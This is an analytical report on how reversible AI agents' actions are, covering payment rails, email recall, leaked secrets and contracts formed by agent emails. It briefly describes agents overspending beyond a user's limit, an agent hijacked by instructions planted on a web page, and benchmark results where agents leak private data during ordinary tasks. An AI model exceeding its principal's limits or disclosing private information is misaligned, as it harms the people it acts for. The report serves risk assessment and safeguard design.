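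Under Med and colleagues' definition, both actions are strongly reversible because fairness guarantees that the agent will eventually succeed. Canonaco and colleagues ask instead whether the agent can reverse an action within a budget *k* even in the worst case. Adding to the cart meets this test with a budget of 1, while ordering fails it with any budget. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the agent to restore the exact earlier state. A customer who only wants the money back can stop after the cancellation or the return, which uses 1 or 10 units of the budget, and never enters the loop.

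Canonaco and colleagues also analysed 1,871 actions from 20 sets of planning problems.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Recovery guaranteed, with a limit on its cost | 383 |
| Recovery guaranteed, but no limit found | 506 |
| Recovery possible, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Not classified | 813 |

A yes-or-no test would treat the first two groups alike. It is unclear how often the difference matters in practice, because 504 of the 506 actions come from a single set of problems, and a wider search might find a limit for some of them. The last row matters more, because the tests left 43% of the actions unclassified even in small artificial worlds with complete descriptions, which a company's office systems lack.

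Whether undoing an action requires someone else's help is closer to a yes-or-no question. Either the company's administrator can restore the server, or the company has to ask another party, which may or may not have a duty to help. A hotel with a free room will probably sell it again, and a provider may have promised in its contract to restore deleted data. The new holder of the domain may owe the company nothing, or may dispute that the transfer was a mistake. Estimating how likely the other party is to agree is mostly guesswork, but anyone can check whether a contract obliges a supplier to act.

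### How long an undo window has to be

Even when a provider states its time window in days, someone has to notice the mistake before the window closes, and software often gives no warning. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes transactions that are correct as far as the database can tell but later turn out to be mistakes for reasons outside the system. For example, a refund to the wrong customer goes through, and nobody learns of the mistake until the right customer complains.

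Suppose people notice an agent's mistakes after 10 days on average, and a mistake that nobody has noticed is equally likely to come to light on any given day. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of mistakes noticed within a window of *w* days is

1 − e^(−*w*/10)

This is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, for a 30-day window and 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, for a two-day window. If the company needs three days to find the right person and complete the repair, it has to notice the mistake at least three days before the window closes.

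| Undo window | Noticed before it closes | Noticed with three days to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18% | 0% |
| 7 days | 50% | 33% |
| 30 days | 95% | 93% |
| 90 days | 99.99% | 99.98% |

A seven-day window misses half of these mistakes, though a developer filling in a label may think it generous. The formula depends only on the ratio of the window to the average delay, so noticing mistakes twice as fast helps as much as doubling the window. If the average delay fell from 10 days to two, even the two-day window would catch 63%.

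The average alone isn't enough, however. Suppose people notice nine mistakes in ten after one day and the tenth only after 91 days, at a quarterly review. The average is still 10 days, but a two-day window and a 30-day window both cover 90% of mistakes. A company that wants to know how reversible its agent's actions are therefore needs records of how long people took to notice each past mistake.

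### A few tiers or a finer scale

One argument for using a few tiers is that any score has to be divided into a few ranges before an agent can use it to choose whether to act, notify someone, ask or stop. Grinsztajn and colleagues reject actions whose estimated reversibility falls below a chosen threshold, and Canonaco and colleagues' budget *k* also works as a threshold. Tiers are also easier to enforce. An auditor can use a log to check whether an agent followed the rule "no deletion without a confirmed backup", but would struggle to show that an action scored at 0.83 should have scored 0.78.

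Canonaco and colleagues' results offer some support for tiers. The team assigned costs to recovery steps in three ways. The average cost of the lowest-cost recovery rose from 4.5 under the first to 17.2 and 19.6 under the others, but every action stayed in the same class. This is unsurprising, because the classes depend mainly on whether a recovery path exists and whether it contains a loop. Still, two developers who disagree about costs can agree on the class.

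Scores can also suggest more precision than they have. In one set of logged airline decisions, raising the pass mark for Kang and colleagues' hand-weighted score from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the share with an acceptable undo sequence from 36.6% to 17.6%. Nobody could defend a difference of 0.05 between two guessed weights, yet it would have changed the result for about a fifth of those decisions. A single number also hides the kind of loss involved. A score of 0.5 might describe a booking with a guaranteed half refund or a domain that the company has an even chance of recovering in full. That difference matters if the company could not survive without its domain.

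The case for degrees is that tiers discard information the company often has. A booking with a €20 cancellation fee and one with a €2,000 fee both fall in the compensable tier, so the tier gives an agent no reason to prefer the first. If the company later decides to accept fees of at most €50, it can apply that limit immediately to any fees it has recorded, but someone would have to review every tool that has only a tier.

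Both arguments are sound, but they concern different quantities. Contracts often specify the fee and the length of the window, so recording them as numbers involves no false precision. A rough category is better than a decimal for the chance that a stranger will cooperate, since no document specifies it. The most defensible approach is probably to record the fee, the window and the person who can carry out the recovery as separate facts, then use a published rule to derive a tier from them. That keeps the auditor's check simple and lets a developer see why two actions share a tier. It takes more work than assigning a single label and isn't worthwhile for tools whose mistakes are always trivial.

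### Evidence that could settle the question

One useful test would be to have several people independently classify the same calls, first using tiers and then using a score, and check whether they agree. They would all be given the same facts about backups, fees and permissions, because many of Sufi's disagreements with the registry were about the facts of recovery. If raters had to guess those facts, we would learn little about the scale from their disagreements.

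The comparison would also have to allow for luck, which favours schemes with few tiers. Suppose 90% of calls are reversible and two raters each answer "reversible" 90% of the time at random. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of calls without looking at any of them. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 91% of calls and would agree on 82% by chance, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. For a numerical score, the natural measure of agreement is the difference between the raters' scores. If they typically differ by 0.2, a pass mark of 0.80 cannot reliably separate an action at 0.75 from one at 0.85.

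Raters can agree and all be wrong, so the second test would be a recovery drill. Testers would let an agent make mistakes in a copy of a company's systems, wait a realistic length of time, then have someone try to repair the damage, recording the cost, the time and whether the repair worked. A finer score would be worth the extra effort only if it predicted those results better than the tier did. Kang and colleagues did not run the undo sequences they scored, so their results cannot show whether an action scored 0.99 is easier to recover from than one scored 0.81.

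## When a payment can still be taken back

Hsu and colleagues rate every movement of funds as irreversible, and Partnership on AI rates starting a financial transaction the same way. Developers who think in terms of sagas class a payment as compensable, because a refund can make up for a charge. Each view fits some payments. A company whose agent wires $40,000 to a fraudster will probably never get the money back. A company whose agent charges a customer's card $500 too much can refund the excess the same afternoon without asking anyone. If the agent moves $500 from the company's current account to its savings account, a bookkeeper can move the full amount back.

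The three cases differ in who holds the money after the mistake. If an outsider holds it, the company's chances of getting it back depend largely on the payment rail (the network that carried the money, such as a card network or a wire system).

### Authorisation, clearing, settlement and finality

Suppose a shopper pays a shop $500 by card. At authorisation, the shop asks the shopper's bank to approve the payment, and the bank sets $500 aside. At clearing, the banks exchange the details of their payments and work out what they owe each other. At settlement, the shopper's bank pays the shop's bank. Finality is the point after which nobody can cancel that transfer, even if one of the banks fails.

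Until clearing, the shop can void the payment, which releases the $500. After settlement, the shop can no longer void it, but the shopper can still dispute it for months. If the dispute succeeds, the shopper gets a chargeback, a new payment that takes the money back from the shop. A final payment can therefore be offset by another payment, but not cancelled.

In law, "authorised" also means that the account holder agreed to the payment, so a bank can approve a payment that the holder never authorised.

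### Reversal rules by rail

Card payments and direct debits are "pull" payments, in which the payee asks the payer's bank for money. Wires, instant payments and cryptocurrency transfers are "push" payments, in which the payer sends the money. The rules make it much easier for payers to get a pull payment back, because the payee started it and the payer may not have agreed to it.

In the US, the Automated Clearing House (ACH) carries salary and bill payments in batches, Fedwire carries large wire transfers, and RTP and FedNow carry instant payments around the clock. SEPA is the equivalent set of schemes for payments in euros. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

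| Rail | When it is final | Who can reverse it, and why | Deadline | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Settles in one to three days but stays open to dispute | The cardholder, through the issuer, for fraud, non-delivery, faulty goods or a duplicate charge | Usually 120 days | The shop, if it loses the dispute |
| ACH debit | Settles by the next banking day but stays open to return | The payer, through their bank, if they did not authorise it | 60 days for consumers, two banking days for most business debits | The business that took the money, or its bank |
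| ACH credit | Settles within a banking day or two | The sender, for a duplicate, a wrong payee or a wrong amount | Five banking days | The sender, if the payee's account is empty |
| Fedwire | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank | The receiving bank, if it agrees, for instance after a duplicate | No guaranteed window | Usually the sender |
| RTP and FedNow | Within seconds | The payee's bank, at the sender's request and normally with the payee's consent | No guaranteed window | The sender, or the bank if a consumer did not authorise it |
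| SEPA Instant | Within ten seconds | The payee's bank, at the payer's bank's request and normally with the payee's consent | Ten banking days to ask after a duplicate, 13 months after fraud or a wrong account number | The payer, or the payer's bank if the payer did not authorise it |
| SEPA direct debit (the Core scheme) | Settles on the due date but stays open to refund | The payer, for any reason | Eight weeks, or 13 months if unauthorised | The payee |
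| UK Faster Payments | Almost at once | A consumer, small business or charity that a fraudster tricked into paying can claim reimbursement | 13 months | The two payment firms, half each, up to £85,000 |
| Stablecoin | Seconds to minutes on most networks | Nobody, though the issuer can freeze the tokens | None | The sender |

The rules also depend on whose account it is. US protection for electronic transfers covers only accounts held for personal or household purposes, according to *§ 1005.2 Definitions* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. A company whose office agent overpays a supplier has to rely on its contracts and the shorter business deadlines. Five banking days are usually a week, which was long enough to catch only half of the mistakes in the earlier example.

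The best chance to stop a wire is before the bank sends it. Wells Fargo's terms allow it to delay a digital wire that it detects as erroneous or unauthorised. Once a wire has been sent, US commercial law allows the banks to cancel it if it was a duplicate, too large or addressed to the wrong party, but the receiving bank has to agree. If the recipient has already spent the money, the sender may have to sue.

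Under UK reimbursement rules that have applied since October 2024, a payer can get their money back even when a push payment is final. The rules cover deception but not mistakes, so they do not help if an agent misreads an invoice and pays a real supplier twice. They refer to someone deceiving a consumer, so it is unclear whether they cover a fake shop that deceived only the consumer's agent.

A stablecoin issuer's power to freeze tokens is of limited use to a payer who wants money back. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address from moving USDC, and Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim. Issuers generally do this when courts or police ask. A freeze alone doesn't return the money, and a thief can exchange the tokens for another currency within minutes. Someone who has lost $500 is unlikely to get a court order in time.

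### A mistaken $500 purchase on three rails

Suppose a man tells his shopping agent to buy a lens for his camera and spend at most $600. The agent pays $500 for a lens that fits a different make of camera, and the man finds out a week later.

Paying by credit card helps less here than he might expect. The shop sent exactly what the agent ordered, so he cannot claim that the goods never arrived or differ from their description. He could claim that he never authorised the purchase, but that is doubtful. His best hope is the shop's returns policy, which would also apply if he had paid by instant transfer or stablecoin. The payment method matters much more when the problem is a different one, such as non-delivery.

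| What went wrong | Credit card | RTP or FedNow | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong lens. | He returns it if the shop allows. | He returns it if the shop allows. | He returns it if the shop allows, and the shop sends a new payment. |
| The agent retried after an error and paid twice. | He disputes the duplicate charge. | His bank asks for the money back, and the shop may refuse. | He asks the shop, if he can tell who owns the address. |
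| The shop was fake and sent nothing. | He disputes the charge, and the shop has to show that it delivered. | His bank asks, and the fraudster ignores the request. | He has no practical remedy unless the issuer freezes the tokens in time. |

A chargeback moves the loss from the shopper to the shop. A duplicate charge that is compensable for the shopper may therefore leave an honest shop with a dispute fee and extra work for its staff. Two companies could reasonably put the same payment in different tiers because one makes it and the other receives it.

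Debit-card payments are harder to take back than credit-card payments but easier than instant transfers. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a November banking conference that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. US credit law treats undelivered goods as a billing error. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* lists unauthorised and incorrect transfers among the errors for electronic transfers, but not undelivered goods. A debit-card holder whose order never arrives therefore depends on the card network's rules. A draft amendment in the US House in June 2026, which has not become law, proposed adding goods that the consumer did not accept or never received to the list of errors.

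### Whether an appointed agent's payment is "unauthorised"

If the agent had ignored the man's limit and spent $900, he would probably call the payment unauthorised. Anthropic's classifier would too, since it treats anything beyond the user's instructions as unauthorised, but the payment may still count as authorised under US payment law.

According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a consumer who reports an unauthorised debit card payment or bank transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The cap rises to $500 for reports within 60 days, after which there is no cap. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised. But these limits protect the consumer only if the payment counts as unauthorised.

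Under the CFPB text, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. This excludes transfers started by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or access code. If that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given, the official commentary says the consumer is "fully liable" until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

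This rule doesn't fit agents well, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the man made the $900 payment himself, using the agent as he would a banking app. Or it could argue that the company running the agent is the "person", and that he gave this company his card details. He would lose under either argument. The lens might also count against him, even though he didn't want it, because it could be considered a benefit.

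The consumer's best reply may be that he never gave the agent general access. If the agent held a payment token limited to $600, a $900 payment exceeded both his instructions and the access he gave. He could add that a consumer can judge whether to trust a sister or a colleague but has no comparable way to judge a language model. Neither argument has an obvious answer in the text, which uses the example of a family member or co-worker.

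The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or code from the consumer by fraud or robbery. This may not cover a hijacked agent, because an attacker who plants instructions on a web page deceives the agent rather than the consumer and may never see the card number. The Consumer Bankers Association lists payments by a compromised agent among the open questions.

Credit cards have their own $50 limit, which does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on how things reasonably look to the other side. A shop that receives valid card details from an agent cannot see that the agent's owner said $600, so this test may be harder for the cardholder than the debit card test. The association calls the position unclear at best. It represents banks, which would save money if customers were liable, but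 the wording of the regulations supports its doubts.

Banks are now using their terms to make customers responsible for what AI agents do. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since 24 November, lets the bank treat requests through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that major US banks are making customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. These terms can't override the US statute on electronic transfers, which does not let consumers sign away the rights it grants. If a court decides that an agent's overspending is unauthorised, the statute's cap on customer liability will apply whatever the contract says.

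California is examining whether the banks are shifting these losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). At the November conference, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, which would put the loss on the party best able to prevent it. But few people would sue over a $300 overspend, and the providers' terms often require arbitration and rule out class actions. Lawyers quoted in the summary of Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation. Until a court rules, a developer cannot safely assume that a bank will refund an agent's mistake.

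### Mandates, disputes and refunds in the agent payment schemes

Several new schemes let agents pay. They are much more developed on proving what the user agreed to than on getting money back.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, uses signed permissions called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. If the shopper is present, they see the final basket and sign for it. If not, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs for a particular basket with its own key. The shop checks the basket against the limits, and the provider of the payment details checks the payment. Ordinary software, not a language model, must make these checks because the protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

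If the mandate sets a $600 limit, the shop should reject the $900 lens. If it accepts the order anyway, the signed records show its failure, which makes the payment easier to reverse. But the $500 lens for the wrong camera passes every check unless the limits also cover the make. If it passes, the mandates would prove that the man set the limits and that the agent kept to them. That evidence helps the shop and the bank more than him, and makes the payment harder to reverse.

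AP2 also reduces the risk of paying twice, since an agent may not present the same advance permission again unless the previous attempt was rejected. The protocol leaves dispute handling to others. PayPal, which supports AP2, writes that accountability stays with the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not with the agent.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) argues that valid cryptographic proof of a transaction doesn't show that the seller kept its side of the contract. For example, a buyer could have a signed receipt for a lens but receive an empty box. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) therefore proposes combining AP2's mandates with proof of delivery, escrow and a way to hand over disputes. Both papers are drafts by one person and have no official standing.

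The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how buyer, agent and seller interact at checkout. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that sellers keep their own back-end systems and payment processing. Refunds therefore still depend on the seller's policy and the payment rail used.

Visa's and Mastercard's agent programmes use the existing card networks, so the ordinary chargeback rules apply. Mastercard Agent Pay gives the agent a token in place of the card number and limits its spending, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a way to record what the user wanted. In May 2026 the companies contributed it and AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the body that standardised passkeys, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog.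 The blog also reports that Visa has connected its agent payments to ChatGPT.

Chargeback rules are still written for purchases made by a person, so none of the usual grounds quite fits an agent's bad choice. According to the software company Robylon, American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents on its network. If that includes honest misjudgements, the buyer could be compensated for the wrong lens even if the shop refused to take it back. But the promise is company policy, which American Express can change.

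x402 works quite differently. A website answers an agent's request with a price, the agent sends a stablecoin payment, and the site delivers. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes the design as "one-shot, instant, irreversible, and small", and considers it right for data and computing but wrong for goods that arrive later. An agent that pays two cents for a weather report doesn't need a refund procedure. One that pays $500 for a lens does.

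Coinbase and Shopify's Commerce Payments Protocol, from 2025, adds a procedure for returning a buyer's money on a blockchain. The money first goes into escrow, held by a program that neither side controls alone. The shop can capture the money when it ships or void the hold. If it does neither before the deadline, the buyer can reclaim the money without anyone's consent. After capture, the shop can still send a refund. Every transfer on the blockchain is final, but the buyer can still get the money back if the shop disappears before capturing it. This is good evidence that finality is not the same as irreversibility. The protection ends at capture, so a dishonest shop could capture the money and send nothing.

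### Which tier each payment supports

| Payment | Tier | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Between the principal's own accounts | Restorable | Higher if there is a fee or a lock-in period |
| A charge that the principal can refund | Compensable | Higher if the charge empties the customer's account and other payments fail |
| SEPA direct debit, Core scheme | Compensable | Costly to reverse after eight weeks, unless unauthorised |
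| Card | Compensable for duplicates and non-delivery | Costly to reverse if the agent chose badly and the shop refuses returns |
| ACH debit | Compensable for a consumer who did not authorise it | Costly to reverse for most companies after two banking days |
| ACH credit, Fedwire, RTP, FedNow, SEPA Instant and Faster Payments | Costly to reverse | Irreversible in practice if the payee is a fraudster, except where a bank must reimburse the payer |
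| Stablecoin sent to an outsider | Irreversible | Costly to reverse if the payee is known, compensable while the money is in escrow |

The case for a single irreversible class is strongest inside a bank, where the class covers actions such as settlement, and rating a few smaller payments too high takes only some extra staff time. The case is much weaker for a shopping agent, because users would soon develop approval fatigue if every $12 card payment were in the same tier as a $40,000 wire.

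"Payment" is too broad a category because recovering the money depends mostly on the payment rail, the payee, the type of account and the type of mistake. A developer can know the first three before the call but not the mistake, so to assign a cautious tier they have to assume a bad one, such as paying a fake shop. Under that assumption, a credit-card payment is still compensable, but a stablecoin payment is irreversible.

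An agent may also choose which payment rail to use. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments over new rails that avoid card fees, although those fees fund the card networks' protections. An agent told to save money could buy the same $500 item from the same shop with a stablecoin instead of a card, saving $10 but giving up the right to a chargeback. A payment tool that can choose its own rail therefore belongs in the tier of the least reversible rail it can use.

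## Whether disclosed information can be recalled

Undoing a disclosure would require removing every copy of the information, including what people remember. Unlike a shop that refunds $500 and no longer has the money, a customer who deletes a price list still knows the prices.

Suppose the office agent attaches the wrong file to an email, and a customer receives the company's price list for a rival buyer. Within minutes, the customer's mail server has stored the message and a phone has shown a preview. A backup may hold another copy, and the customer may have forwarded the email to a colleague. If the agent had put the list on a public web page instead, a search engine could have indexed it, an archive could have saved it, and an AI developer could have collected it as training data. Deleting the original removes none of these copies, and a customer who has read the list may remember the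 rival's prices at the next negotiation.

### What email recall can reach

Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message* explains that recall works only between work or school accounts in the same organisation, which rules out Gmail addresses, and only for recipients who have not yet opened the message. The "undo send" option in Microsoft's consumer email delays sending by 5 or 10 seconds, so it can only stop a message that hasn't been sent yet.

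In July 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that a company would be able to let trusted outside organisations recall messages they had sent to its staff. The feature is off by default, and the receiving company has to put the sender on an allow list, so an agent that writes to a new customer can't rely on being able to recall the message.

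Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* gives the default age limit for recall as 365 days, which administrators can change to anything from five minutes to ten years. However, the disclosure can be undone only until the first recipient opens the message, which could happen within seconds if that recipient has an agent that reads incoming mail. A developer who entered 365 days as the undo window for an email tool would therefore greatly overstate it.

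Encryption offers better protection. Office 365 IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) recommends encrypting confidential email so that only a chosen audience can open it. If the agent sends the message to someone outside that audience, that person can't read it. Like a backup, encryption helps only if someone set it up before the mistake.

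### Secrets that someone can replace

A leak does less harm if the information stops being useful.

| Information | Can anyone make it useless? | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | Yes, by replacing it | Anything an intruder read before the replacement |
| Payment card number | Yes, the bank issues a new card | The shops' knowledge of earlier purchases |
| Unannounced deal | Not at once, but the secret loses its value when the company announces the deal | Trades and rival bids made before the announcement |
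| Fingerprint | No, although a system can stop accepting it | The person's loss of a secure way to prove their identity |
| Diagnosis | No | The patient's loss of control over who knows |

A leaked key can be replaced, but owners often leave it working. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that, of the leaked credentials that had worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian explains that teams put off replacing a key because doing so can break the live systems that depend on it. The figures cover only credentials that GitGuardian can test, and the company sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. Even so, a developer shouldn't class a leaked key as compensable just because it can be replaced. Someone also has to notice the leak, and the key's owner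 needs a way to change it without an outage.

Agents may be making leaks of secrets more common. GitGuardian reports that public code changes written with Claude Code's help contained secrets about twice as often as public code changes overall. This comparison doesn't show whether the agent was responsible, since people may use it for different kinds of projects.

### Duties to erase, and trained models

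The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people some power to have copies of their data erased. Under Article 17, an organisation must erase someone's personal data on request in certain cases, for example if it processed the data unlawfully. If it had made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other organisations that the person wants links and copies erased. Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

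These duties are most useful when the company knows who received the data. If the agent sent a patient's record to one supplier, the log shows whom to notify. If it posted the record on a public page, there is no complete list of recipients. The law has exceptions, including freedom of expression and legal claims, and does not apply to purely private use by an individual. It also covers only personal data, so a company that leaks its own price list has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Even a recipient who is willing to erase the data may miss a copy. A disclosure is therefore hard to reverse when erasure requests are the only remedy.

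Information is even harder to recall once a model has been trained on it. The developer can't find and delete what the model learned from one document, because the model doesn't store it separately. The surest way to remove the information is to retrain the model without the document, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust a model until it stops producing the information. But researchers have often recovered supposedly removed knowledge with a little further training, so a model that no longer repeats a fact may still contain it. The developer also can't change copies that other people have already downloaded.

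Cankurt (2026), in *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026*, reports that Truffle Security found 221,303 working credentials in public training datasets. The owner of a credential could make every copy useless by replacing it, but a patient whose diagnosis was in the same datasets would have no way to replace the diagnosis.

### How a read-only call discloses

An agent that searches the web has to tell an outside service what it is looking for. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested how much these searches reveal. They gave agents 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required both private company documents and web searches. A second model then tried to work out what the documents contained from the searches alone.

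In one example, the agent searches the web twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at Lee's Market. It finds the answer, 15%, in a private document, and its next search, on another subject, includes "15%". Each search looks harmless by itself, but an observer who sees all three can infer the private figure.

| Version of a small model, Qwen3-4B | All questions in a chain correct | Private information leaked |
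|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to answer well | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to answer well and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |

The last version answered almost as well as the second with about an eighth of the leaks, so the agent didn't need to disclose most of this information to do its job. This version still searched more often than the original model but named the company in fewer of its searches. The test assumes an observer who sees every search in order, as a search provider might, so other observers would probably learn less.

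The result also depends on the observer's ability. On 100 of the chains, the usual observer detected leaks in 38.3% of the original model's runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 detected them in 52.0%. A provider that keeps its search logs could therefore learn more from them later with a better model.

Clicks can disclose information too. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay, using prompts that mixed the request with irrelevant personal details. The agents disclosed those details five times as often through clicks and browsing as through typed text. In the paper's example, a user who needs glucose test strips has also mentioned a divorce, and the agent clicks on a product labelled "Divorce Party". The model that counted the disclosures was told which details were private, so it may have counted clues that a shop would miss.

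Reading a local file can also send its contents to another company if the agent's model runs on that company's servers. Younesi measures this exposure by the amount of text sent to the remote model, and warns that sending less text does not guarantee privacy. All ten agents in *PrivacyPeek* (2026) retrieved data outside the scope of their tasks, at rates from 6.77% to 51.95%, and agents that completed more tasks tended to retrieve more of it.

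A web search is read-only in the sense that it changes nothing, but the query itself can disclose information. Searching the company's own calendar for "takeover meeting with Northgate" reveals nothing to outsiders, while typing the same words into a public search engine could reveal the deal. Waghmare and Sufi therefore counted web visits as possible leaks when they replayed recorded attacks.

### How often agents overshare

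Three recent benchmarks test whether agents disclose private information during ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. They use contextual integrity, the idea that whether someone may share information depends on the setting it came from and who receives it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) gives the example of a shopping list that a user can share in full with family but not with a colleague who asked only about office supplies.

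*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated workplace messages. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents in working copies of applications such as email, calendars and chat. In one *AgentCIScope* task, a recruiter's agent had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and it included a sensitive background check it had found during the task.

| Study | Tasks | Tasks with a disclosure, from best to worst agent |
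|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 125 workplace cases | 15.8% to 50.9% |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 personal and office requests | 13.7% to 98.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 office tasks | 32.5% to 94.4% |

These rates don't represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a test agent had already leaked something, and Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks. Comparisons between agents are more informative. Every agent in *AgentCIScope* completed at least 93% of its tasks, so skill at the work did not prevent leaks. A single run without a leak is weak evidence of safety, because even the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, leaked on 32.5% of tasks at the first attempt and on 46.0% at least once in five attempts.

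The agents were best at protecting information that looks sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the card details they were supposed to protect and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A bank can replace a leaked card number, but nobody can replace the personal facts that the agents leaked most often. Most preferences are harmless, but a hotel booking beside a cancer clinic may reveal more than a card number would.

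Many schemes raise an email's tier only if the recipient is outside the company, but the agents Fu et al. tested generally leaked more to coworkers than to outsiders. GPT-5, for example, disclosed something sensitive in 36% of messages to superiors and 17% of messages to outsiders. Internal leaks are easier to contain because email recall works best within a company, but a rule that covers only external email would have missed the candidate's background check.

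### The strict view and containment

Waghmare and Sufi place any intended delivery of content to an outsider in R4, their highest tier, and do not let a company lower that tier to suit its own systems. The rule is easy to apply because the software only has to identify the recipient, not judge whether the content is sensitive, a judgment agents often get wrong.

The rule is less clear for messages that accompany another action. If the agent moves a meeting and the calendar notifies the attendees, Waghmare and Sufi base the tier on how easily someone can move the meeting back. They acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. If the meeting is called "Northgate takeover: final price", an outside attendee learns as much from the notice as from an email.

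The rival view is that some disclosures can be contained well enough to justify a lower tier. Encrypted files and replaceable keys are the best examples, because containing them doesn't depend on the recipient's goodwill. A document sent to the company's lawyer is a weaker example. The lawyer has a duty to keep it confidential, but the company can't check that nobody else has seen it. An unopened message is weaker still, because the agent can't know before sending it how soon the recipient will open it.

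The strict view is right that none of these measures makes a reader forget. But it puts "Thank you, see you on Tuesday" in the same tier as a patient's diagnosis, so people would have to approve many harmless messages. A reasonable compromise is to keep the highest tier as the default and allow exceptions for harmless content, such as a fixed appointment reminder, and for disclosures that the company has arranged in advance to contain. Similarly, a confirmed backup can lower the tier of a file edit.

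### One email under three schemes

Published schemes rate the same act, an email to an outside recipient, quite differently.

| Source | Rating | What the rating measures |
|---|---|---|
| Younesi | R2, the second-highest of four tiers | Whether outsiders can see the effect, or it involves money or privacy |
| Waghmare and Sufi | R4, the highest of five tiers | Whether anyone can take the information back |
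| Anthropic | Irreversible | Whether the call belongs in a count of irreversible actions in real use |

The numbers are not on a common scale. Younesi's examples of R3, the tier above, include deleting a recurring calendar event, so the scheme, read literally, ranks emailing a diagnosis to a stranger below deleting a weekly meeting. This ranking makes little sense as a measure of harm, but Younesi uses the tiers only to help decide when a small model should hand over a step.

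Waghmare and Sufi's scheme requires someone to approve the email because it is rated R4, while Anthropic's rating only adds it to the 0.8% of calls counted as irreversible. Anthropic scored risk separately, and automatic meeting reminders averaged only 1.7 out of 10, although the information can't be taken back once attendees have read it. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, judging it by whether a second message can repair the damage.

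Each of the four ratings can be reasonable for the question it was meant to address, so a developer who borrows one should first check that it fits their own question. The most useful facts for deciding whether an agent may send an email unattended are who will receive it, whether anyone could make its contents useless afterwards, and how much harm the recipient could do with them. On that basis, an agent could confirm Tuesday's appointment without asking but would need approval to send the price list.

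## When an agent's words bind the person it acts for

Suppose a supplier offers the office agent's company cleaning products at €400 a month for two years, on the supplier's attached terms. The agent replies by email, "Agreed, thank you." That reply probably commits the company to pay €9,600, even though it is technically no different from "Thank you, see you on Tuesday". Both are short messages that change no files and reveal no secrets.

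### Offer, acceptance and authority

A contract usually forms when one side makes a definite offer and the other accepts it. Most contracts need no signature or paper document. In English and US law, the words are taken to mean what a reasonable reader would understand by them, even if the sender meant something else.

If an employee had sent the email, a court might also ask about authority. Actual authority is the power the company gave the employee. As with credit cards, apparent authority depends on how the company's conduct reasonably looks to the other side. A sales manager whose employer has secretly banned discounts can still commit the employer to a discount, because the customer doesn't know about the ban. Reliance is a separate ground for a claim. Someone who reasonably acts on a careless statement and loses money may be able to claim compensation even without a contract.

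An AI agent is probably not an "agent" in the legal sense. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law, argues that legal agency is a relationship between two persons, so an AI agent is only a tool of whoever uses it (article reviewed in Mik, 2026, *A Warning on Agentic AI*).

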